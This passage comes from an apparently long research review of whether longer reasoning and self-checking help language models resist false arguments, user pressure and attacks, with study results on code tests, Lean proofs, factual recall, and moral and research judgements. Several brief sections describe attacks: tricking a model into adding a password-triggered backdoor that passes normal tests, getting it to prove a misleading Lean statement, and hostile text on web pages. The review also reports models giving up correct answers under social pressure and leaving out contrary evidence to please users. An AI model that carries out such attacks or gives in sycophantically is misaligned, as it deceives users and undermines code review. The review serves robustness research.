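Models can also vote on whether an answer is right. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen model judge with the majority verdict of nine. On mathematics, the judges accepted so many of the same wrong answers that nine verdicts were no better than one. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority verdict raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidate answers. These judges weren't checking their own work, but the result contradicts the idea that more checking always helps most in mathematics.

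### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Programmers usually check code by running tests, which give a program inputs and compare its output with the expected result. A persuasive argument can't change a test's result, but tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Stroebl and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list. It also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

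Iyengar found that wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests when they came from better models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because better models make subtler mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that had passed the tests were more likely to be wrong when they came from weaker models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first is about the share of wrong programs that pass and the second is about the share of passing programs that are wrong.

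Both can be true because weaker models write many more wrong programs. Suppose right programs always pass. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 95% of its passing programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 88%. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one.

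A model solves the easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The error rate among accepted programs therefore rises with the number of attempts, as Stroebl and colleagues found.

Rejecting good programs can also hurt results. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs real software, with a language model judging the repairs. When the agent had only one attempt at each problem, discarding the repairs that the model rated poorly cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Filtering became worthwhile when the agent had several attempts.

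An attacker could make tests much less useful than these figures suggest. Ordinary mistakes can occur anywhere in a program, so some will be in the parts that the tests cover. But someone who tricks a model into adding a backdoor can have it open only for one secret password, and the program will then pass every normal test, however often the tests are run.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker avoids the problem of incomplete tests. A person or a model writes the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless the checker has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof. It may fail to accept a valid one, but as Stroebl and colleagues point out, this matters less because the model can try again.

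Even fairly good substitutes for perfect scores lose much of the benefit. In a simulation reported in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, selecting the best of 4,096 answers using scores that had a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' true quality produced only half the improvement that perfect scores would have. The simulation did not include anyone trying to exploit the scores, which would reduce the improvement further.

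In August 2026 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) drew attention to a Lean proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry about Simon's algorithm for a problem known as DCP. The proof shows that the algorithm's cost divided by its chance of success is at least $2^{n/9}$, where $n$ measures the size of the problem, so this ratio grows exponentially with $n$. Readers who doubt the result can read the definitions and the final statement, then run the checker, without following every step or trusting the authors.

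DeepSeekMath-V2 accepts a proof with high confidence when 64 checks find no fault in it. That is a demanding standard, but all 64 could miss the same gap, especially if an attacker had written the proof to hide it. Lean would reject the proof because of the gap, no matter how persuasive the proof was.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Without tampering with Lean, an attacker could get the model to prove a slightly different statement that looks like the intended one. Someone still has to check that the statement matches what was intended, and there is no formal test for that.

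Lean is an outside verifier, so if a model resists an attack because Lean rejected a false proof, this shows the value of a checkable task, not that the model can check its own answers.

### Separating checks from repetition

Song, Lu, Stav, Shao, Stroebl and their colleagues measured how well models did on ordinary problems, as did Zhang, Iyengar and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. None of these studies tested models under attack.

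The SAT results come closest to linking checking with robustness, since the models kept nearly all their right answers when asked to reconsider. But a neutral request to reconsider is much milder than a false argument. With reasoning off, even the most stable model in *Who Flips?* abandoned more than a sixth of its right answers when given false arguments.

Researchers could add the same kind of pressure to SAT and compare one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among short ones, using the same total number of tokens. If both worked equally well, repetition might be enough to explain the gain in robustness. The most informative problems would be those where the argument had made the wrong solution the model's most common answer. Voting makes errors more frequent on these problems, so if longer reasoning still led the model to the right solution, checking would be a much more likely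 explanation.

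## Factual questions: recognising an answer the model cannot recall

Factual questions fall between arithmetic and moral questions. A claim about the score of a basketball game is true or false, so there is something to check, but a model can't work out the score the way it can work out a sum. If the score never appeared in its training data, reasoning won't supply it, and rereading a guess won't show whether the guess is right.

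Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, state this limit formally. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, and $\hat{R}$ the answer it gives after any amount of reasoning without outside sources. Then

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The final answer can't reveal more about the truth than the model already contained. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the chance of failing to give the right one is at least

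$$1-\frac{I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday, with 365 possible dates and a model that has no information about the person, the bound gives a minimum failure rate of 88%. The bound is loose, since a random guess would fail 99.7% of the time, but it doesn't depend on how long the model reasons.

Even with this bound, reasoning could still help with facts that a model has learned but can't recall. If the model would recognise the right answer on seeing it, it could in principle generate candidates as it reasons until one looked right.

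### Two measurements that seem to conflict

Song and colleagues doubted that this would work, because they expected a model to need the same knowledge to check a trivia answer as to produce it. They tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, and accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%. The generation-verification gap stayed below one percentage point for every model and was sometimes slightly negative.

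Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it. This factual gap is one of three kinds they distinguish. Nobody outside an AI company knows how often a given fact appeared in a commercial model's training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and trained eight open models on them. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right, once with the correct cure and once with a wrong one. The training data contained no questions of these kinds.

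With too little exposure to a fact, no model could produce or verify it. With more exposure, every model could verify the fact but not reliably produce it. With enough exposure, most models could do both, although the smallest Phi-4 model never fully reached this stage. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off well above zero.

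Davidson and colleagues also replaced facts by rewriting the training sentences to give a different answer and continuing training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. This makes sense because the new sentences did not include a statement that the old answer was wrong. News reports about real changes often omit this too.

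Commercial models showed a milder version of the problem with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given position a week earlier or later than they were at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Someone trying to mislead a model may therefore do better with a claim that used to be true than with an invented one. Having the model check the claim repeatedly won't help if it accepts both the outdated claim and the correct one each time.

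Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models they tested had already seen the facts often enough to reach the last stage. That sounds wrong for models that answered at most 41% of the questions correctly. It could still be partly right, since a model that had fully learned 41% of the facts and never seen the others would also have no gap, but only if very few facts were partly learned.

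A simpler explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Song and colleagues had each model filter its own answers, so the wrong answers it had to reject were ones it already found plausible. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the candidate answers themselves. Their raw gap is verification accuracy minus recall accuracy, which overstates the ability of a poor verifier because guessing yes or no is right half the time. GPT 5.4 Nano recalled nothing in their tests and scored 39% on verification, worse than guessing, yet this counts as a raw gap of 39 points. They define a score that corrects for guessing, but the gaps they tabulate for commercial models are uncorrected.

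The two results are compatible because a model may be able to judge someone else's claim but not to tell its own right answers from its mistakes. It needs the first ability when a user presses a false claim and the second when it has to find the answer alone.

### A dispute about a basketball score

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the value of verification with two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of a professional basketball game from 2013. Alice is right. For games from that period, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob each ask the model to verify their own score, and its two verdicts are independent.

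| Verdicts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

If they toss a coin whenever the verdicts don't settle the matter, Alice wins 84% of the time.

Asking GPT 5.4 for the score directly would be more useful than the coin flip Davidson and colleagues compare it to. When the model recalls the wrong score, it will usually be some third score rather than Bob's, so a direct question would also favour Alice in most of the disputes it settled. Verification is better mainly because it settles 70% of disputes in her favour, while a direct question would settle 50%.

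These figures probably overstate how well GPT 5.4 could check its own answers. If half its recalled scores are right, and it accepts 80% of right scores and 12% of wrong ones, then 87% of the scores it accepts should be right, a gap of 37 percentage points from the original 50%. But the researchers made their wrong scores by randomly changing the real ones by up to ten points. The model's own wrong scores are ones it assigns a high probability, so it would probably accept more than 12% of them. The Natural Questions result suggests that the real gap could be close to zero.

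### More effort with the same recall

The same experiments on commercial models produced the result most relevant to robustness. Davidson and colleagues asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and raised the reasoning effort from low to medium. The table gives averages over the three subjects.

| Model | Recalled correctly | Accepted true claims | Rejected false claims |
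|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 64% → 61% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 54% → 43% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% → 0% | 49% → 69% | 29% → 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 83% → 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 75% → 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 56% → 63% |

Extra reasoning changed recall by no more than one point in any of the six models, and overall verification accuracy by no more than four. But it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false claims. GPT 5.4 was about 2.3 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one at both levels of effort, so the extra reasoning did not make its acceptance better evidence that a claim was true. More reasoning also made it easier to get a false score past GPT 5.4 Mini. The two larger Gemini models barely changed, and the smallest accepted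 fewer claims of both kinds.

GPT 5.4 could tell true claims from false ones, yet extra reasoning didn't make it harder to mislead. This is evidence that being able to verify answers isn't enough for extra reasoning to improve robustness, but it doesn't show whether that ability is necessary. The test also included only one increase in reasoning effort, and the model may already have done all the useful reasoning at low effort.

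In a wider test, Zhao and colleagues had 14 reasoning models answer factual questions from memory. They varied the length of the reasoning by changing effort settings or token budgets, or by repeatedly adding "Wait". Most models did not become more accurate with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its scores almost didn't change. The main exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which often couldn't finish their reasoning on the smallest budgets.

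Several models also gave more wrong answers as they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. Two models made fewer errors, but mostly because they declined more often. Longer reasoning seems to have affected how often the models attempted an answer more than how much they could recall.

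An example from gpt-oss-20b shows how this can happen. Asked about an award, it began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They report that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but only 17% of the way through at high effort. But the model's reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer probably still appeared later, after about three times as many tokens.

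### Turning reasoning on

Reasoning does help recall compared with no reasoning. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the text before it in the original article. They counted a fact as known only if the model could correctly answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

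The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning turned on, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. We would expect this from the formal limit.

Reasoning also helped a lot where models could recognise an answer they struggled to produce. GPT-5 scored 74% on questions that reversed the order of the original text and 83% on the others, but most models found reversed questions no harder in multiple-choice form. With reasoning on, GPT-5 gained 19 points on the reversed questions and 12 on the others. This fits with the model proposing candidate answers and recognising the right one.

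However, reasoning can improve recall even when it contains no candidate answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with normal reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the additional computation mattered. The benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

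The content of normal reasoning also helps, because it produces related facts that make the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly when the researchers turned reasoning off and supplied the first nine kings. The model does not need to check its answer for this to work.

Without a check, factual mistakes in a model's reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4% of final answers to SimpleQA questions were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was wrong. Question difficulty explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question. Choosing only attempts whose facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. They identified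 those attempts by having the same model check each fact with a web search, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found its mistakes from memory.

Like majority voting, better recall can raise accuracy without self-verification. It may also improve robustness, because a model that recalls a fact more firmly should be harder to talk out of it. However, neither study pressured the models to change their answers.

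### Users who insist

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) did pressure the models in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. The table compares results with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5 Mini) and on, averaged over the five kinds of request.

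| Model | True claims affirmed | False claims challenged |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium effort) | 64.2% → 75.1% | 45.1% → 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8% → 69.8% | 54.7% → 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0% → 77.3% | 59.7% → 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini (medium effort) | 74.3% → 74.1% | 63.3% → 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% → 82.8% | 71.6% → 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% → 86.2% | 68.6% → 73.7% |

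All six models challenged more false claims with reasoning on. The Qwen models also doubted more true claims, but this loss was smaller than their gain on false ones. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims, partly because they gave fewer neutral responses. This made them less accurate on partly true claims, where a neutral response was correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on these fell from 18.5% to 5.0%.

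Low-effort reasoning again provided most of the benefit. GPT-OSS 20B's overall accuracy rose by almost 10 points between no reasoning and low effort, but by less than 2 points between low and medium effort.

These results favour reasoning more than those of Davidson and colleagues, where OpenAI's models accepted more false claims at higher effort. The starting points differ, and so do the claims. A false claim about health often conflicts with other facts the model has learned, which it can use when reasoning, whereas a basketball score that is four points out conflicts only with the correct score. If this explains the difference, having several independent ways to check a claim matters more than whether the claim has a definite truth value.

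Reasoning didn't remove the effect of insistence. When users made the strongest demands, models with reasoning on still failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims. Models may sometimes have complied without believing the claim, since a user who demands an article supporting a claim hasn't asked whether it is true. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases, and in 43% it showed the model selecting favourable information, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. A model that leaves out contrary evidence has at least partly recognised the problem, so better checking might not change what it writes.

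Results are similar when the pressure comes after the model has answered. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models with a switchable reasoning mode resisted persuasion much better when it was on. But *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that objections containing more reasoning persuaded models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct, and that casual but confident objections were also very effective.

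A model can abandon a correct answer even when the user gives no argument against it. In an example from Li and colleagues, Claude 4.5 correctly identified Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus when the user said that most people disagreed. The model had just explained that iron oxide gives Mars its colour, so it could recall and check the fact. It gave too much weight to a claimed consensus, and a clear rule about when to defer to a user might have helped more than another check.

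### Checking claims against evidence

The limit on what reasoning can add applies only to a model without outside information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions about obscure facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

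As with the attacked pictures, the model needed a way to check its answer even when the question had a definite one. The extra reasoning may also have helped the model search more or search better, rather than check the results more closely.

Political fact-checking shows a similar contrast between reasoning and evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 claims. Its six ratings range from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

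Standard models answering from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did slightly better in most cases, and those that improved gained 0.06 on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 below its ordinary counterpart. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but didn't help the Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a source. When given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90.

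That last figure is a poor measure of how well models weigh evidence. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the right claim was among the first six results 98% of the time, so a model mostly had to find the matching claim and copy the rating. Models with search had some of the same advantage, since the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini linked to the exact PolitiFact article in almost half of their responses. The ratings also involve judgement, so two careful people could agree on every fact behind a politician's claim and still disagree about whether it was "Half True" or "Mostly False".

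Nobody had tampered with the evidence in these tests. The web pages that Zaremba and colleagues used to attack OpenAI's models did contain hostile text, but it was an instruction to output a particular word, and the right answer was also on the page. A page that stated a false answer would be harder to resist, because it would contain no suspicious instruction, and a model that couldn't recall the fact would have to find a second source or judge how far to trust the first.

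## Value-laden questions: what can be checked without an agreed answer

Suppose a hospital is short of a drug, and its policy gives priority to patients with "a reasonable chance of recovery" without saying whether 20% is reasonable. Whoever wrote the policy could clarify it, but a model advising the hospital can't work out from the wording which number they had in mind.

Even with a precise rule, people could disagree because they hold different values. Two doctors can accept the same survival figures and read the policy the same way, but disagree about whether younger patients should come first.

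Other questions are hard because the results that would answer them don't exist yet. A funder choosing between two research proposals may only find out years later which leads to better work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) simulates this delay by having AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature published up to 2025, then comparing them with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The agents did much worse than the people, mainly at turning promising directions into concrete approaches. But the 2026 papers only show which ideas researchers chose to pursue, and those may not have been the best ones.

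### Checking the parts of a contested request

A model can check much of an argument even when people disagree about the values involved. For example, a hospital with one course of treatment left might ask a model which of two patients should get it.

| Patient | Chance of survival without and with treatment | Further years of life if the patient survives | Expected years gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
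| Aged 30 | 40% → 60% | 50 | 10 |
| Aged 70 | 20% → 60% | 15 | 6 |

If someone argues for treating the younger patient because the treatment is more likely to save them, the model can show that this is false, because the treatment raises the older patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and the younger patient's by only 20.

The argument for choosing the 30-year-old because they have more years left to live gets the facts right, and the model can also check its consequences. If the 30-year-old had another illness that left them only two years to live, the same argument would favour the 70-year-old. Anyone who still chose the younger patient would need a different principle.

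The model can also check its recommendation against the hospital's policy, which may forbid using age. And it can change the patients' nationality or income to see whether the recommendation stays the same.

None of these checks can show whether the hospital should maximise years of life or lives saved. Some people think everyone has an equal claim to be saved, while others think people who have lived less have a stronger claim. A model that reasons for longer can set out both positions, but it can't choose between them by calculation.

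The generation-verification gap is therefore well defined for the factual premises but not for the verdict. If self-verification is what protects a model, longer reasoning should help much more against an attacker who supplies a false survival rate than against one who accepts all the facts and argues that the young deserve priority. Comparing the two attacks on the same cases would be a good test of this view.

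### Measuring robustness without an answer key

Researchers can measure some kinds of robustness without knowing the right verdict, by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the verdict changes. The change might be to the wording, the order of the options, or the opinion that the user expresses. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[v(x_i)\neq v(x_i')\right]$$

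Here $x_i$ is the original version of case $i$, $x_i'$ is the altered version, $v$ is the model's verdict, and the bracket is 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match. If reversing the order of the options changes 30 verdicts out of 200, the flip rate is 15%. Verdicts can also change when the question stays the same, so researchers need a baseline. If asking the same question twice changes 10 of the 200 verdicts, the baseline is 5%, and the order probably accounts for about 10 of the 15 percentage points.

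Models can have high flip rates even on tasks they already do in practice. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), researchers had 11 models choose the better of two research ideas in 500 comparisons, then swapped the order of the ideas. Ten of the models had flip rates between 7.5% and 29.4%. GPT-4o changed its choice 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choices.

A model that always recommends the younger patient has a perfect flip rate of zero, even if the treatment would do that patient no good. A test therefore also needs changes to the case that matter to the decision, such as reducing the younger patient's benefit to nothing, which should usually change the recommendation.

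Social pressure is harder to classify than word order. A bare "I think the answer is A" gives a model little reason to reconsider. But an expert's opinion may be evidence, particularly about the facts, so a model that changes its verdict after hearing from an intensive care specialist isn't necessarily being sycophantic.

### Moral dilemmas with and without reasoning

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos and pandemic triage. Each model gave a yes-or-no judgement on each scenario three times in each mode, and named the ethical framework it was using from a short list. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality, age or criminal history.

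| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed with reasoning | Stated framework changed | Cases with inconsistent verdicts across versions, out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% | 2 → 1 |

With reasoning, the number of cases with inconsistent verdicts across the different versions fell from nine out of 50 to five, which is weak evidence that reasoning can help models treat similar cases alike. On ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, the number of inconsistent pairs rose from two out of 50 to four, but both changes are too small to show much.

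The changes in verdict were also small compared with ordinary variation. When the same request was sent three times, the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the stated framework on 4 to 22, depending on the model and mode. Claude's low rate of change may reflect how little it reasoned, since 33 tokens is about two sentences.

Reasoning also seemed to bring the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. The average number of agreeing pairs, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But on four of the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, one model disagreed with the others after reasoning. Madur selected the disputed scenarios because the models had disagreed on them once, so some of the convergence would probably have appeared in a second run without reasoning. The models may also agree on a contested question only because they were trained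 on similar text.

A more detailed experiment shows that a flip rate can depend heavily on what counts as the same verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models 20 established moral dilemmas and collected 1.35 million answers. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed the action, with "yes" and "no" printed in either order. With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often when doing so required answering "yes" than when it required "no". It must have answered "no" to almost everything, so comparing only the words of its answers would have made it look almost perfectly stable.

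A model could honestly answer "no" both times if it neither approved nor opposed, but most of the models did have a view that the yes-or-no format obscured. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of responses clearly chose one course.

Reasoning reduced some of these biases and left others in place. It cut Sonnet 4.5's 91-point difference by 70 points, and similar differences in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 by about 30. At its maximum setting, Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favouring the last option, but was still influenced by the words "yes" and "no". GPT-5.4-mini got worse, going from a 1-point difference without reasoning to 19 points and then 11 points at successively higher settings.

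In another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning produced an improvement that did not appear in the yes-or-no test, where the difference stayed at 7 to 9 points at every effort setting. When the options were labelled A and B, the model strongly preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed, but this preference fell from 42 points to 22 as effort rose.

These experiments also show why null results at low effort are hard to interpret. At its low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of requests, so a comparison between "no reasoning" and "low effort" would mostly have compared responses produced without reasoning in both conditions.

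A low flip rate doesn't prove that reasoning made a model robust, because the model may have had strong leanings to begin with. Huang found that format changes mattered most when a model was close to undecided. Gemini 3 Flash looked unbiased partly because it was close to undecided on only three of 18 dilemmas, and two strong, opposite pulls cancelled out. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 and still barely moved when the format changed, which is much better evidence of robustness.

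Reasoning could therefore lower a flip rate just by making a model more decisive. In an open model that Huang examined, deliberation roughly halved the range of cases over which the model wavered. An irrelevant cue might influence such a model as strongly as before but change fewer of its verdicts. The added consistency would still be useful in practice, but the model wouldn't have become better at recognising that the cue is irrelevant.

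### Opinions under social pressure

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether step-by-step reasoning stops models from adopting other people's opinions. The researchers used 3,076 questions with no agreed answer, including everyday moral dilemmas and items from a survey of social attitudes, and about the same number with definite answers. Each model first answered a neutral version of each question. The researchers then added a different answer, either as the user's own view or as the suggestion of a Stanford professor, and measured a flip rate that counts only changes to the added answer.

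The six models adopted the suggested answer more often on questions without an agreed answer, and deferred more to the professor than to the user. Step-by-step reasoning usually reduced this deference. The self-verification view would predict the difference between the two kinds of question, but it doesn't explain why reasoning helped at all on matters of opinion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B were exceptions. On questions without an agreed answer, they adopted the user's opinion more often when they reasoned step by step. When the opinion came from the professor, reasoning helped every model except Claude. Reasoning also made Claude easier to sway on questions with definite answers. Of the questions it had first answered correctly, it switched to the user's wrong suggestion on 8% without reasoning and 17% with it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, reasoning reduced that share from 38% to 8%.

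These are old models, and most of them reasoned only when prompted to. The exception, OpenAI's o3-mini, reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, so for that model the experiment compared two amounts of visible explanation.

Feng and colleagues also looked at cases where three small open models accepted a suggestion when answering without reasoning but resisted it when they reasoned. Most often, the models neither mentioned the suggestion in their reasoning nor spent extra time on the suggested answer. They seem to have worked out their own view without visibly checking the suggested answer. When models gave in on a matter of opinion, their reasoning typically listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out the drawbacks.

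Researchers can also measure whether a model's actions match its own stated judgement without an answer key. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) had two small models think about what was morally at stake before acting, and compared this with a non-moral task of the same length to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of the extra computation. Llama-3.1-8B went against its own judgement about 30% as much after moral reasoning as after the other task. For OLMo-3, the figure was about 72%, but a 512-token limit cut off its reasoning more than 90% of the time.

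These proportions were almost the same whether or not the scenario put the model under pressure. So the reasoning seems to have made the models act on their judgements more often in general, though the study could have missed a modest extra effect under pressure. The study also can't show that the judgements were good, because a model with terrible values would score higher too if it acted on them more reliably.

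The length of a model's reasoning is, by itself, a poor guide to its sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found only weak correlations between the two in models that accept images, and the direction varied between models and kinds of pressure. However, the researchers didn't control the length, and models may write more when a question is hard.

None of these experiments tested political even-handedness directly. Researchers could ask a model for the best case for a higher minimum wage and the best case against it at each level of reasoning, then have people from both sides rate the answers. The raters could judge whether the two answers were equally good without agreeing on the right minimum wage. They would have to score quality as well as balance, because both answers could be equally bad.

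### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge AI safety research, where proposals often concern risks from future systems and nobody can yet test whether the work will prove useful. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

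The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model is right if it chooses the proposal the researcher scored higher.

Other researchers would agree with these labels about 77% of the time, according to an estimate that compares scores from researchers outside the discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60% at maximum effort. Almost all the others were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, including models such as Opus 5 that were among the best at other work.

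Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum. The gain was the same, from 46% to 58%, when it had to score each proposal separately. None of the other four models in this comparison improved in both formats. A 12-point gain amounts to only about 11 pairs, and the same proposals appear in several pairs, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. If it holds up, it is evidence that reasoning can help on a question whose answer has no practical test.

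Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right, much worse than guessing. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points.

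Here too, the models seem to have consistently applied the wrong standard. More reasoning wouldn't necessarily fix that, because a model can carefully check a proposal against the wrong standard.

The labels have problems too. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. The paper's timetable supports the ten-minute estimate. More time and better tools could improve both the labels and the models' judgements. Each label also records only one confident researcher's preference, so a model could disagree with it and still be right about which project would succeed.

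### Why disagreement doesn't settle the matter

People can disagree about a question that has an answer, so the experts' initial agreement of only 53% doesn't show that no research proposal is better than another. Baig and colleagues transcribed the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---:|
| Someone misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
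| Someone didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

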